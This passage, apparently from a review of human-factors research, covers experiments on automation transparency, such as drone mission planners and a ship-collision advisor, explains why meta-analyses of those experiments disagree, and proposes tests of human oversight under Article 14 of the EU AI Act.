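*Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools six of these experiments. With the fuller display, people accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster, reported less workload, and rated trust and usability higher. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations, and they leaned further towards agreeing. In the first of the paper's two new experiments, proper use rose from 88% to 92% and the bias *c* moved from −0.30 to −0.48, but people did not get significantly better at telling right plans from wrong ones (sensitivity).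 This result resembles Redesign 2 in the table above. Sensitivity did improve across all six experiments, and that pattern is closer to Redesign 1.

Gegoff and colleagues randomly assigned 193 people to a program that was reliable on 65% or 90% of missions, and to a display that showed either the final scores alone or also the calculation behind them. A mission counted as unreliable if any information was wrong, even when the recommended plan was still the best. People who saw only the scores were worse at using correct advice from the 65% program than from the 90% program. This difference largely disappeared among people who also saw the calculation, so seeing it helped people recognise good advice from a program that often failed.

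The fuller display did not help people catch the rare failures of a good program. Among people who had it, the correct-rejection rate was 76% with the less reliable program and 65% with the more reliable one. With the simpler display and the more reliable program, the rate was 67%, so the extra detail made no difference. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the calculations once they trusted the program, though the researchers did not track where anyone looked. The evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is moderate, because it comes from a planned comparison and the broader test for an interaction was not significant. The drop is still a reason to distrust correct-rejection rates from tests with many errors.

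Several attempts to make people check more carefully have failed. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the program monitored people's trust and, when it was too high or too low, told them to take their time and examine the display. This feedback did not improve their use of the advice, but a fuller display did. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* let people choose when to see the fuller display. They opened it on about 41% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult, and were no more accurate than when the researchers chose for them. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, and the fuller display did not offset the loss.

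These results are hard to reconcile with the first IMPACT experiment, where fuller displays raised the rate of correct rejection considerably. The kind of error may explain the difference. IMPACT participants had been given outside information that contradicted the plan, and a display of the planner's assumptions showed them where to apply it. In the Australian task, the program had overlooked or miscalculated something already on the screen. People had to redo part of the calculation to catch the error, and they may have relied on the neat chart of the program's own figures instead. Evaluators should therefore test both kinds of error and report the results separately.

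### Steering clear of another ship

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two other forms of transparency. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision while a program called Caskade advised them to turn left or right. The navigation rules they had learned favoured turning right, to pass behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes better.

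In an earlier study, students followed 48% of Caskade's correct advice to turn left and 85% of its wrong advice. For the first new experiment, with 72 students, the researchers made Caskade take the navigation rules into account and told the students that it did. These students followed 61% of the correct advice to turn left and 68% of the wrong advice. Both changes are improvements, but the comparison is with an earlier study rather than a control group, and both the program and the instructions had changed. The effect on safety is also unclear. Pharmer and colleagues report wider gaps between the ships when discussing the first experiment, but conclude from both experiments together that the gaps were about the same as before.

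In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence beside each piece of advice, and the other half served as a control group and did not. Seeing the confidence figures made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the program. Students who saw the figures followed 61% of the wrong advice and the control group followed 51%, a gap that could be due to chance.

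The confidence figures themselves may be part of the reason.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 58% |

The display showed a difference of about ten points when the real difference was more than forty. A student who read "67%" had little reason to treat the advice differently from advice marked "77%". The experiment is therefore a fair test of those particular figures but a weak test of accurate confidence information in general.

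A display should help students judge which advice to follow. Pharmer and colleagues hoped that students would follow the advice about as often as it was right, which is a poor target because students can meet it while following the wrong advice. If a program is right 75% of the time and a student follows it on a random 75% of occasions, choosing the other direction on the rest, the student is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

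The experiments also show why a trust questionnaire cannot replace a behavioural test. Students who trusted Caskade more tended to follow it more, but the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.67, so trust accounted for only about 20% to 45% of the variation in how much they followed it.

### Why the reviews disagree

With results this mixed, the natural step is to combine them, but the three main attempts reach different conclusions.

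| Review | Experiments or studies | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Narrative | A generally beneficial trend, with variation |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Statistical | Clear benefits for accuracy and speed |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 in the pooled analysis | Statistical | No proof of an average benefit for task performance |

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed controlled experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, supervised it or monitored it. The effects of transparency varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display. Because the review is narrative, it does not estimate the size of any trend it describes.

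*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) estimates how much transparency helps. Pharmer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the meta-analysis, summarise its result inconsistently, calling the benefit for accuracy large in their introduction and small to medium in their discussion. They also report that transparency made people depend more on automation, which fits the Australian finding that people lean further towards agreeing.

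In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. There may still be an effect that ten varied studies were too few to reveal. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) found 46 experiments that met its criteria, which included random assignment, and 30 of them measured task performance. The pooled analysis covered only experiments that compared a display with and without one particular type of information.

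That choice explains much of the disagreement. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm all as transparency. A broad definition brings in more studies and makes an average effect easier to detect, but the average then describes no particular display. Using a narrow definition makes the studies more comparable but leaves few of them. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the studies' quality or the risk that journals had published mainly positive results. The outcome measures matter too, because overall accuracy can rise through a gain in proper use with no gain in correct rejection. Pooling studies that report only overall accuracy will not reveal this.

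Even a clear average benefit would not tell a designer what to expect from a new display. Suppose the average effect is 0.4 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.1, and true effects vary between displays with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.2 to 0.6. But the prediction interval, which covers the likely effect of one new display, is roughly

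0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4² + 0.1²),

or −0.4 to 1.2. The average is positive and the next display could still make people worse. Each display needs its own test.

### Students, short sessions and scripted errors

Most of this evidence comes from people who don't do the job. The Australian participants were mainly students trying an unfamiliar task for the first time, in a session of two to two and a half hours. Those in the collision-avoidance experiments took part online for about 45 minutes. Tests with students can show whether a display is readable, but students have no professional knowledge with which to challenge a bad plan and no career at stake.

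Some evidence comes from experts. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear power plant simulators. The first two found benefits from showing crews what automatic controls and protections were doing at the level of individual components. More capable automation may be harder to make transparent. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary, a 2019 study by Skraaning and Jamieson found that, as automation grew more capable, people given more information performed worst, although their trust was better calibrated.

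The planners in the student experiments were also simulated, and the researchers decided in advance when and how each one would fail. This makes it possible to score correct rejection, but real planners fail in unscripted ways, and their errors tend to cluster. If the forecast is wrong, every drone in the area may have a bad plan on the same afternoon. A designer can make planted errors more realistic by taking them from the planner's own past failures and repeating some of them in groups.

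### What Article 14 asks for

For some planners, this kind of evidence will be useful for legal reasons once Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, applies. Under the 2026 amendments, it is due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws.

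The article requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. It lists what the overseer must be able to do, and designers can test most of these abilities.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A test that could provide evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Plant failures of several kinds, and ask in which conditions the planner is unreliable |
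| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Measure correct rejection again after weeks of mostly good plans |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask people to predict the next action and the outcome, and score the answers against what happens |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Present a bad plan, and time how long people take to put a better one into effect |
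| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar | Hold unannounced drills in a simulator, and time how long the system takes to reach a safe state |

The second requirement is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a provider could add a warning about overreliance and have users tick a box to confirm that they have read it. But people can know about this tendency and still rely too much on the planner, so their correct-rejection rate is better evidence than a ticked box.

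The article sets no pass mark, so a provider has to argue that its results are good enough for the risk. Putting the measured rates into the override formula shows how much worse a bad plan would have to be than a needless refusal for the oversight to do more good than harm.
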